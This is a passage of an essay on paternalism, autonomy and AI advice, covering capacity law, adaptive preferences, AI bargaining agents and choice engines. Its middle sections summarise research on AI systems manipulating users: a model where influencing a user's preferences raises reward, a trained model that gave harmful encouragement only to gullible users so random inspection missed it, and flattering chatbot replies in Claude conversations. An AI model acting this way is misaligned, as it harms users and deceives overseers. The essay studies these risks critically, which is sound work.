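A student who likes TikTok and voted against the rule is in a different position. If the others include her because her posts would draw them back, they are restricting her for their own sake, and she can ask whether feeling left out is a serious enough harm to justify that. If they include her because they think she would study better without the app, the rule is paternalistic towards her. If the rule would work just as well with an exemption for her and the others still refuse one, they are probably acting for what they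 think is her own good.

The experiment also treated dissenters better than most laws would, because the researchers promised to compensate them. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense, since many students value the platforms. The researchers see more promise in changes to app design and in voluntary limits that groups adopt together. Their participants were all adults, so the study is only indirect evidence for age limits on social media. Banning one app may also move people to others. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people value other social apps substantially more when a ban removes everyone from TikTok than when they are the only ones to leave.

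### When everyone shares the costs

In a country with public health care, taxpayers help pay for an injured motorcyclist's treatment. The Rhode Island court used a similar argument to uphold the state's helmet law. The argument turns a harm to oneself into a harm to others, and it has no obvious limit. Skiing, overeating and staying in a stressful job can all cost the public money, and so can the saver's investment if she loses everything and then claims benefits.

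The argument that harming oneself imposes costs on others would cover many more choices in a post-AGI world where most people lived on publicly provided income and care. Nearly every risk a person took would affect a common budget, and AI systems could estimate the cost of each one. But automated care could be cheap, and an economy that no longer needed human labour would lose little when Feinberg's bachelor drank away his evenings. It would be strange if a person's freedom to ski depended on which of these effects was larger.

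The shared-costs argument also has weaknesses that don't depend on forecasts. Risky habits sometimes have no net public cost. A smoker who dies at 65 stops drawing a pension, so a government that cared only about its budget might have to encourage smoking. The public also decided to cover these costs, often by making everyone join the scheme. If a state forces people into public insurance and then cites the expense as a reason to control their habits, it is using one restriction to justify another.

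Most importantly, people can repay the costs their risks impose on the public. A rider who buys full insurance for his own head injuries no longer leaves the public with the expense. If the state still requires him to wear a helmet, it must have another reason, most likely his own good. Shared costs are therefore a better reason to charge people for large, well-documented expenses than to forbid the activity. But a fee that a rich skier barely notices may keep a poor one at home.

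### Letting AI agents bargain

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* to replace many uniform rules with individual prices. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. Usually it isn't, because someone has to find everyone affected, negotiate terms and enforce them, so governments impose one rule on everybody. Krier expects personal AI agents to do this work at very little cost. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel trucks more to enter their street, and a truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for the British agency ARIA based on a similar expectation.

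Krier also applies the idea to sugar. A sugar tax falls on everyone who buys sweets, including people who will never burden the health system. Under his scheme, an insurer's agent would examine a customer's diet, estimate its future cost, and offer her a lower premium if she let her own agent discourage sugary purchases. She could refuse, but if she accepted, she would be consenting in advance to the interference, as Odysseus did. Agents might also help people out of collective traps. A student could tell her agent in confidence that she would leave Instagram if half her friends did, and the agent could search for enough people with matching conditions without binding anyone else.

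Krier concedes that bargaining has to start from somebody's right, either to make noise or to have quiet, which determines who pays whom. He would leave the choice of starting right to existing law and democratic politics. He also concedes that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash, and that one resident can block a deal by demanding an absurd price. To deal with such holdouts, he suggests that neighbours form clubs that make a single joint offer, and that people pay a tax on the price they claim. Courts would still have to enforce contracts, and the state would have to stop anyone who planned to release a deadly pathogen, since no bargain would protect the victims.

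The sugar offer may be less voluntary than it looks. If most customers accept, the insurer could charge more to anyone who refuses, and a woman on a low income might have to let its software inspect her diet to afford any cover. She also needs an agent that is loyal to her. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, predicts that firms will design these agents and profit from them, and that the results will depend on whether agents can operate across platforms. Krier thinks customers would quickly abandon a disloyal agent, but this assumes they can tell when an agent is disloyal.

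Even perfect bargaining would settle only conflicts between people. If the saver has no dependants and will never need public support, nobody else suffers a harm that an agent could bargain over. Anyone who still wants to stop her transfer has to argue that it would be bad for her, or that the choice isn't really her own.

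## Checking whether the choice is the person's own

A soft paternalist may stop the saver only to find out whether her choice is voluntary, or to help her make it voluntary. That limit depends on having a good test of voluntariness. A choice may fail the test because she is unable to make the decision, or because someone else has largely made it for her by influencing her. The law has a detailed test for inability. Influence is harder to judge, and AI systems make judging it even harder.

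### The ordinary test of capacity

In England and Wales the test comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person lacks decision-making capacity if she cannot do at least one of these things:

1. understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding;
2. retain that information, even if only for a short time;
3. use or weigh it in making the decision;
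4. communicate the decision by any means.

The inability must also result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works, such as dementia or severe intoxication. The test applies to one decision at one time, so the saver might be unable to weigh a complicated investment after a head injury but still be able to choose where to live.

The Act presumes that people have capacity, and anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. Before concluding that she lacks capacity, others must take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not treat her as incapable "merely because" her decision is unwise. A strange choice can still be a reason to look more closely. If a lifelong careful saver suddenly sends all her money to a company she heard of yesterday, her bank may reasonably wonder whether she is ill. But it then has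 to identify which of the four abilities she has lost. An assistant's forecast that she has a 90 percent chance of losing the money is not evidence about her capacity, because it only measures the investment's risk.

The ability to use or weigh information is the hardest to assess in practice. Someone with severe anorexia may recite the risk of death accurately and still be unable to let it affect what she eats. But an assessor who dislikes a decision can too easily say that the person has not weighed the facts, when she has weighed them and reached a different conclusion. A fair assessor checks whether the facts play any part in the person's reasoning and leaves her to decide how much they should count.

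If a person lacks capacity, the Act lets others decide in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether a less restrictive option would work just as well.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life and obliges states to provide the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that the law recognises, whereas mental capacity is the skill to make decisions. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that no state may remove a person's legal capacity because her mental skills are poor. It called for *supported* decision-making, in which helpers explain, remind and interpret but the decision remains hers. If nobody can discover what she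 wants after serious effort, the helpers should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her interests.

Both approaches favor helping people make their own decisions. The Act's duty to do so even extends to proposed legislation on assisted dying, because the bill refers directly to the Act, according to *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) on the legal blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy. The approaches disagree about whether others may stop a man in a manic episode from giving away his house. The Act allows this if the mania prevents him from weighing the consequences. Under the committee's reading of the convention, others may not take the decision from him on that ground, though they can remind him of what he has always wanted. This reading protects disabled people from assessors who mistake disability for incompetence,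 but it does little to protect the man from a disastrous choice he would disown within a week. Canada and Australia both ratified the convention with declarations that preserve the option of making decisions on a person's behalf.

AI could narrow this disagreement by making support much better. An AI system could explain a company's accounts at any level of difficulty, repeat the explanation every morning, and help someone who cannot speak to answer. Some people who now fail the Act's test would then pass it, and "all practicable steps" would include much more help. But whoever explains a decision also chooses what to emphasise. Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence for this reason, and they would be as necessary for AI helpers as for relatives.

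*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should not rely on lists of vulnerable groups, such as older users or people with a psychiatric diagnosis, to decide whom to restrict. A person who is not vulnerable in January may be so in March, after a bereavement, and may be easy to mislead about one subject but not another. A permanent label also makes paternalism easier to justify, because it becomes a reason to disregard what she says she needs. The paper proposes that a chatbot respond to signs in the conversation, such as a user who delegates major choices or seems to be under pressure from someone else. It keeps group membership as one piece of evidence, mainly because some risks to children never show up in what a child types.

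### Influence that leaves capacity intact

A woman whose husband threatens her until she signs over her savings may fully understand the document. She has no impairment of the mind or brain, so the Act's test does not protect her. The High Court has a separate power to protect vulnerable adults when coercion or undue influence prevents them from choosing freely. That power was at issue in *Re X*, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) discusses. Threats are easier to recognise than influence that changes what the victim wants, because a threatened person still wants something else.

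In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster thought such a preference undermined autonomy when the person, like the fox, was unaware of the adjustment. A saver whose assistant has blocked every risky investment for five years might adapt in the same way and come to say that she never cared for investing. Elster contrasted this with deliberate self-change, as when someone who cannot afford to travel sets out to enjoy her own city.

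Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating people with adaptive preferences as if they had no autonomy. A woman who eats less than her husband and sons may have made a shrewd bargain in a bad situation, and may make excellent decisions about everything else. Khader considers a preference troubling when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one the person would probably change in better conditions. Her usual remedy is to improve the person's options and discuss them with her, not to overrule her. This account avoids insulting people, but because it depends on a theory of flourishing, it is better at identifying preferences that are bad for someone than preferences that aren't her own.

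Manipulation differs from adaptation because another party causes the change, and from honest persuasion because it bypasses the person's judgement. A chatbot that shows the saver a company's audited losses gives her evidence to weigh, while one that tells her only brave people invest uses her self-image to stop her thinking. Many definitions require the manipulator to intend this, but software may not have intentions. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, instead looks at what a technology invites people to do. Chatbots invite users to treat their output as the words of someone who understands them, even when the users know better. This can affect what users notice and how they respond, whether or not the software intends it.

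The European Union's AI Act takes a similar line in part. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of the following are true:

- the technique has the aim or the *effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
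- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the ban requires significant harm, it may not cover paternalistic deception. If an assistant deceives the saver into keeping her money in a safe account and she ends up richer, she has suffered no significant harm, but the decision was hardly her own. The ban also suits single decisions better than slow changes in taste, since it is difficult to prove what someone would have decided after a year without the system.

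### How a system can gain by changing its user

Companies often train recommendation systems and chatbots to increase some measure of approval, such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings. A system can raise that measure by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which changing the user can be the better strategy.

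In their simplest example, a user named Bob is in either a natural or an influenced state. At each step the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or leave him alone, which returns him to the natural state. Bob scores each action by the preferences he has when the system takes it.

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
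| Natural Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob begins in his natural state and the system tries to collect the highest total score.

1. It shows him a conspiracy theory. He hates it and scores it −100, when leaving him alone would have earned 10.
2. Bob is now influenced, so he scores the next conspiracy theory +100. The total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone twice.
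3. Another conspiracy theory brings the total to 100, compared with 30.

Over *n* steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), or 100*n* − 200, while leaving Bob alone scores 10*n*. Influence scores higher from the third step on, and after ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. Nobody told the system to manipulate Bob, but doing so raises its total because the many good scores from a changed Bob outweigh the first bad one. If natural Bob scored all ten steps of influence by his original preferences, the total would be −1,000.

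Using only Bob's initial preferences does not solve the problem. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his tastes, it would try to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. A system that plans only one step ahead would leave natural Bob alone, but it might still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the click. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if every version of Bob it could produce would prefer the result to no action, so in Bob's case it must do nothing.

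The researchers then tell another story with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. It nudges her into exercising anyway, and afterwards she is glad and wants it to keep nudging her in future, even when she is tired. Most people will be more comfortable with the trainer than with the conspiracy theories, but the scores cannot explain why. Even a complete record of what users approved of does not show whether an influence was legitimate. To judge that, we have to consider how the change happened, or which of the person's preferences deserve authority.

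Carroll's numbers are invented, so they show that the incentive can exist but not how strong it is. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for it in a real language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to earn approval from simulated users. Some users wanted to take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Other users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying cigarettes, and would later rate the model well if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead.

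The most worrying result came when only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from background hints that they were gullible or dependent, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. An inspector who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good behaviour. Mixing in more safety training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated and the model is now old, the experiment is evidence that a model can learn this behaviour, but only weak evidence of how often current products do it.

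### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, is the best evidence so far about real users. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Researchers can rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation is the kind that could lead to disempowerment.

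To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the transcripts. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. The models also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

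| Category | Typical pattern | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's belief that strangers are conspiring against him | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | Claude writes a message to a lover and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

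The last column includes conversations with moderate or severe potential. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category, according to Anthropic's summary of the research. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. At these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

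Nearly all of these users took an active part. They asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to text back, and seldom objected to the answer. The researchers count deference as disempowering only when it leads people away from the truth or from what they care about, since people can sensibly rely on a doctor or a navigation app. Some users recognized that this had happened to them after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

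Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs, as expected, since regret was one of the signs. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. A company that trained on such ratings alone would reward some of the behaviour it ought to prevent. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

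Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. This trend comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. It may reflect changes in Claude, in who leaves ratings, or in how willing people are to discuss their troubles with a chatbot, and the researchers cannot separate these causes.

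The study cannot show how many people Claude actually disempowered. It covers only single conversations, so it misses regret that comes a month later and influence that builds up over a year. It found no confirmed distortion of value judgements, but this is weak reassurance because people whose values have shifted may never notice. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people would fare better asking someone else. Someone who asks a loyal friend whether her boyfriend is toxic may also get a verdict that is just as confident and based on evidence just as thin.

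Experiments are better at isolating the effect of AI, and *Who's in Charge?* cites several. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that discussing a real conflict with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found in a randomised trial that people readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off for it in the long run. These experiments support the claim that AI can change what people think and do. There is much less evidence on whether it changes what they want in a lasting way, which matters most for the argument about ownership.

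### Three tests of ownership

A test of whether a choice is the person's own has to separate influences that undermine the choice from ordinary ones, because everyone's preferences have outside causes. People get their religion and their tastes in food largely from their families, and no one thinks this entitles the state to choose for them. If people consult AI systems about nearly everything, someone deciding whether to override a choice will be able to find AI influence behind almost any preference. If that influence were enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would permit overriding almost every choice, just as it would if every factual mistake made a choice involuntary. A company could even shape its customers' wants and then cite that influence as its reason to overrule them.

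Suppose the saver first heard of the young company from a chatbot. For three months, the chatbot praised her insight whenever she mentioned investing, because users reward praise. She now wants to move her savings.

One test is how the preference arose. If the chatbot had given the saver accurate evidence, her wish would be as much her own as one she got from a good newspaper. Since it relied on flattery, there is reason to doubt her choice. This test identifies the wrong done to her, but it is a poor guide to what she should be allowed to do now. A man whose wife tricked him into his first piano lesson may have loved the piano for thirty years, and the trick does not make his love any less his own. The test is also hard to apply, because the saver may have had a thousand conversations with the chatbot that mixed sound evidence with flattery, and nobody can say which persuaded her. A powerful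 AI might reconstruct the causes in detail, but it would find some dubious influence behind nearly everyone's choices.

Another test is whether she endorses the preference once she learns where it came from. Someone could show her the flattering messages, explain why the chatbot produced them, and ask whether she still wants to invest. This respects her judgement, and the pianist would rightly pass. The test fails when the influence has also changed the standards she judges by. Influenced Bob would look at the history of his beliefs and be grateful. In Anthropic's study, most users who showed signs of having acted on distorted beliefs still expressed belief in them rather than regret. Conversely, a person may disown a good decision because she is embarrassed that a machine helped her reach it. Her answer also depends on who explains the influence, since an assistant steering her away from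 investing can make innocent encouragement sound sinister.

The remaining test is whether the preference persists without the influence. The saver could stop using the chatbot for a month and see whether she still believes in the company. If her enthusiasm disappears within days, it probably depended on the praise. But a preference instilled by the most thorough indoctrination would pass, because it no longer needs reinforcement. Some preferences that people value would fail. Diana might stop exercising without her trainer, and a recovering alcoholic might start drinking again without his support group, yet both would insist that the wish to do better was their own. There may also be no way to observe the preference free of influence. In a world where AI systems write the news, teach the classes and advise the saver's friends, switching off one chatbot removes only one source of influence.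 If she switched them all off, she would also lose the information she needs to choose well.

The tests fail in different cases, so they work better together than alone. They are also better used as reasons to check a choice than as reasons to cancel it. The Mental Capacity Act's presumption that a person has capacity unless shown otherwise is a good model. Anyone who wants to override a choice should have to identify a specific influence that bypassed the person's judgement and show that it probably made a difference to this decision. "AI shaped her preferences" is not a sufficient reason, just as "she is old" is not. The standard also shouldn't rise as machines get better at tracing causes.

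If the saver's choice fails the test because flattery produced her wish to invest, that is a reason to restore her judgement. It doesn't show what she would have wanted without the flattery, so it doesn't support the decider's own preference. Someone can tell her about the flattery, give her an analysis from a source with no stake in the result, and let her wait a few days if the deal allows it. If she still wants to invest, a soft paternalist has to accept her decision, even though the chatbot partly caused it.

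Bob's case is harder, because disclosure will not move him and his beliefs may survive any delay. A further check is whether he can still weigh evidence against his view, for example by describing the best case for the other side or saying what would change his mind. Many stubborn people who were never manipulated would do badly at this, so doing badly does not by itself justify overriding him. Combined with clear evidence of how the system changed him, it could justify stronger efforts to reach him, such as bringing in people he trusted before. If those efforts also fail, it is unclear whether leaving him alone respects his own choice or one the system produced, and none of the three tests can settle that.

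## Finding out what would be better for the person

If the saver's wish to invest is her own, a hard paternalist who still wants to stop her must show that stopping her would make her better off. People who decide for an unconscious patient face a similar task, because the patient cannot tell them what to do. In both cases the answer depends on what counts as a benefit, and thoughtful people use different standards.

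### Four standards of benefit

An override could benefit someone by any of these standards:

- *Present wishes*: it gets her what she wants now.
- *Informed wishes*: it gets her what she would want if she knew the facts and could vividly imagine the alternatives.
- *Deeper values*: it fits the values she has long lived by.
- *Outside goods*: it gives her things such as health, friendship or knowledge, which improve a life whether or not she wants them.

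A person's present wishes can justify an override only when the person is about to act against them by mistake, like Mill's man who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. The other standards justify more overrides, and they can conflict. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes Mr. R., a married father of three. A riding accident has left him paralysed from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for life. A few days after the accident, with full decision-making capacity, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier he had told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him, and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Suppose he also says that he badly wants to see his son get married next year.

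| Standard | What would be better for Mr. R. |
|---|---|
| Present wishes | Disconnecting the ventilator now |
| Informed wishes | Probably waiting until after the wedding, then asking him again |
| Deeper values | Keeping him alive indefinitely |
| Outside goods | Keeping him alive if family ties rank highest; possibly disconnecting the ventilator if physical independence does |

A competent patient may refuse treatment, so Mr. R.'s doctors would normally have to do as he asks. But if they asked only what was good for him, they could defend almost any course by choosing a standard that supports it. His present wish may come from shock. What he would want if he were fully informed is partly guesswork. His deeper values include a promise he made before he knew what paralysis was like. The most dangerous standard is a list of things considered good for him whatever he wants, because someone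 else writes the list. If it put physical independence at the top, it could count against keeping him alive even if he begged to live.

The four standards give the same answer more often than this case suggests. If the saver mistypes an account number and is about to send money to a stranger, stopping the payment is better for her by all of them. A decider who claims to be acting for someone's good should be able to name the standard being used and say whether the others would give the same answer.

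### Mistakes by the person's own standard

Ben-Moshe distinguishes two kinds of paternalism. An *internal* paternalist thinks a person's judgement is mistaken by her own standard, which may come from her true self or her ideal self. Her true self consists of her most stable and central values, and the evidence for it is mostly in her past. Her ideal self is the person she would be with more imagination or more coherent values, and the evidence for it is mostly in what she would come to think. An *external* paternalist judges by a standard that isn't the person's own. A hospital intern who wants to keep Mr. R. alive because the trauma has made him forget his own values is an internal paternalist. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers her religion mistaken is an external one.

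Ben-Moshe considers internal paternalism easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. It can still be strong paternalism in Dworkin's sense. The intern thinks Mr. R. has chosen the wrong end, not just the wrong means, but judges that end by Mr. R.'s own values.

Mr. R. might reply that he doesn't care what a truer version of himself would choose, and that treatment against his will is an assault. Ben-Moshe therefore also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. If Mr. R.'s wife reminds him of what he once said, and he reflects and changes his mind, the values were plainly his. If only a non-rational conversion could change his mind, the claim that treatment serves his own values is much weaker.

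Talking to the person also helps guard against selective use of evidence. An assistant with ten years of the saver's messages could find signs in some that her true self is cautious and in others that it is adventurous. A company that wanted her money to stay where it was would be tempted to quote only the cautious messages.

### What a paternalist would have to know

Internal paternalism requires a great deal of knowledge. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, accept for the sake of argument that people make systematic mistakes and that policy should serve people's own preferences. They deny that policymakers know enough to do this. The two economists borrow the argument from Friedrich Hayek, who objected that a socialist planner would need knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. A paternalist policymaker would have to know:

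1. what people's true preferences are;
2. how strong each of their biases is;
3. what they already do to control those biases, and how a policy would affect these efforts;
4. how different biases interact, since one may offset another;
5. whether outside help would weaken their self-control in other areas;
6. how all of this varies from person to person.

People's own remedies for their bad habits are easy to overlook. A worker who tends to drink away his wages may take a route home that avoids the bar, or ask his employer to pay him through a bank. *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, a chapter of Rizzo and Whitman's book *Escaping Paternalism* (2019), also describes behaviour that counteracts a policy, such as eating a smaller restaurant portion and then having a snack at home.

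True preferences are the hardest item on the list. Suppose a woman can have $85 in one year or $100 in two. She values money a year away at 80 percent of its amount and money two years away at 72 percent. Today the $85 is worth $68 to her and the $100 is worth $72, so she chooses the $100. A year later she could have the $85 at once, while the $100 is still a year away and worth only $80 to her, so she switches to the $85.

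Her choices conflict, and Rizzo and Whitman ask why paternalists usually treat the patient one as her true preference. She would become consistent if she always used the 90 percent rate and waited for the $100, but also if she always used the 80 percent rate and took the $85. So although the inconsistency shows that something is wrong, we can't tell from it which choice to correct.

Rizzo and Whitman also cite a study of gifts by the economist Joel Waldfogel. Shoppers got 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar from things they bought for themselves than from gifts from friends and relatives. Only partners, and possibly grandparents, chose about as well as the shoppers. If relatives choose worse than the person herself, a distant official is unlikely to do better. But most of the gifts were things like books and sweaters, which people have bought many times before. The finding may not apply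 to the saver, who may never have bought shares in a young company, or to Mr. R., who has never lived on a ventilator.

Better prediction answers much of this objection. An AI system that has observed someone for years could estimate how strong her biases are, notice the remedies she already uses, and see how she differs from her neighbours. Rizzo and Whitman were mainly criticising general rules made by people who lack these facts about behaviour. Prediction is less help with true preferences. Rizzo and Whitman argue that an outsider can find out whether someone wants a better method of self-control only by offering it and seeing whether she takes it. AI could make such offers with little effort and tailor them to each person. For example, the assistant could offer the saver a monthly limit on risky investments, which she would set herself. Whether she accepted would be better evidence of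 what she wants than a theory built from her old messages.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to reconstruct what a person would prefer if errors did not distort her reasoning. They argue that this method treats people as rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells. Psychology does not explain how such an inner agent would form its preferences, so there may be no error-free preferences to recover.

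One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said what prices they would accept for it. Both groups faced the same outcomes, since every student would leave with either a mug or some money. Yet the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

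In another study, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Asking people what makes them happy may not settle such cases either, because their answers also depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

A perfect predictor would not solve this problem. It might predict that a student would take $4 over a mug but, if she owned the mug, would refuse to sell it for $6. It could predict everything she would do and still have no true price to report. More data might make the problem worse by revealing more situations in which she would choose differently.

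Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for electricity when another supplier sells the same electricity for less. Defenders of reconstructed preferences reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. A woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one would skip them if her preferences were consistent with her other attitudes. This reply works well when most of someone's attitudes point the same way. But the saver may want security on some days and adventure on others, with no further fact about which she really prefers. An assistant that blocked her transfer would then be deciding for her what she prefers, however well it predicted her behaviour.

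### The case for choice engines

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who popularised nudges, is more hopeful. His *Brave New World?* (2024) begins with the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who most need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar problem, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A policy can therefore improve average behaviour and still leave people worse off overall.

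Sunstein's alternative is a "choice engine", a tool that takes information about someone's situation and preferences and recommends what to choose. If a car buyer thinks too little about fuel, a choice engine could show her that a model costing $800 more would save her $8,000 over ten years, and rank the cars that suit her as good, better and best. An engine that only lists suitable options may not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might add warnings and extra clicks before a bad choice, while a highly paternalistic one would forbid it. Sunstein favours giving people a lot of freedom because they care about different things.

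Choice engines answer the part of the knowledge objection about differences between people. They work best where most buyers share a measurable goal, such as spending less on fuel. Sunstein warns that they could be crude, have biases of their own or serve a seller's interests. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, such as showing buyers even more expensive cars first. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that personalised engines can respect autonomy and dignity, but again calls for legal safeguards.

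Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the engine has to define the ideal chooser. It has to decide whether a woman who eats at 10 p.m. has lost control or is enjoying her evening, and its answer becomes the standard for judging her. Her later agreement would not show that the engine was right, because years of following its advice may have changed her tastes to fit it.

The essay also relies on Mill's argument that judgement needs practice. It cites a study in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work but 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. Schoolwork is only an analogy for personal decisions.

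### How well relatives and machines predict people

Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues compared patients' answers about hypothetical treatments with their representatives' guesses. The representatives were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

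The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from the wishes of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and medical records. Supporters argue that a more accurate guess would better respect the patient's autonomy and spare relatives a heavy burden.

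Some critics reply that patients care about more than accuracy, since many want their family to decide even if the family may get it wrong. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that facts about similar patients are the wrong kind of evidence, much as a court should not convict someone merely because most people like him are guilty. A model trained on the patient's own words, such as her emails, partly avoids this objection. But she wrote them for other purposes, mostly while healthy. She may also never have thought about the treatment in question, so the model might confidently predict a preference she had never formed.

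Tests of language models that imitate individuals give mixed results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced their answers to a social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 a team at Columbia University built "digital twins" of people from detailed survey data and compared them with the real people in 19 studies. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, but the correlation between their answers and the real people's was only about 0.2.

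These last two figures are compatible because, when most people give similar answers, a model can be fairly accurate by giving the common answer for everyone. The low correlation means that the twins captured little of what distinguished one person from another, and a personal override depends on those differences. Newer models may do better. But neither project tested decisions like Mr. R.'s, and a score on survey questions is weak evidence of how well a model would predict a choice that someone faces once.

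### Choice, satisfaction and a person's good

Even a perfect imitation of a person would predict only what they would choose. *Behavior Latticing* gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to master the subject. A system that learned only from her behaviour would offer to do more of her homework. The paper's system instead tries to infer her motives, for instance that too many commitments leave her no time to learn. In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, its inferences scored higher than an earlier method's for depth (1.17 compared with −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). Knowing her motives would still not settle which of them should prevail.

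Predicting whether someone will be satisfied later is different from predicting what they will choose. The saver's assistant might correctly predict both that she will invest and that she will be miserable when the company fails. A decider can check the first forecast by watching what she does and the second by asking her later. Neither shows whether backing an invention she loved made her life better, because people can be content with a narrow life or unhappy during a worthwhile one. To judge that, the decider also has to choose a standard of benefit, which can't be done by forecasting.

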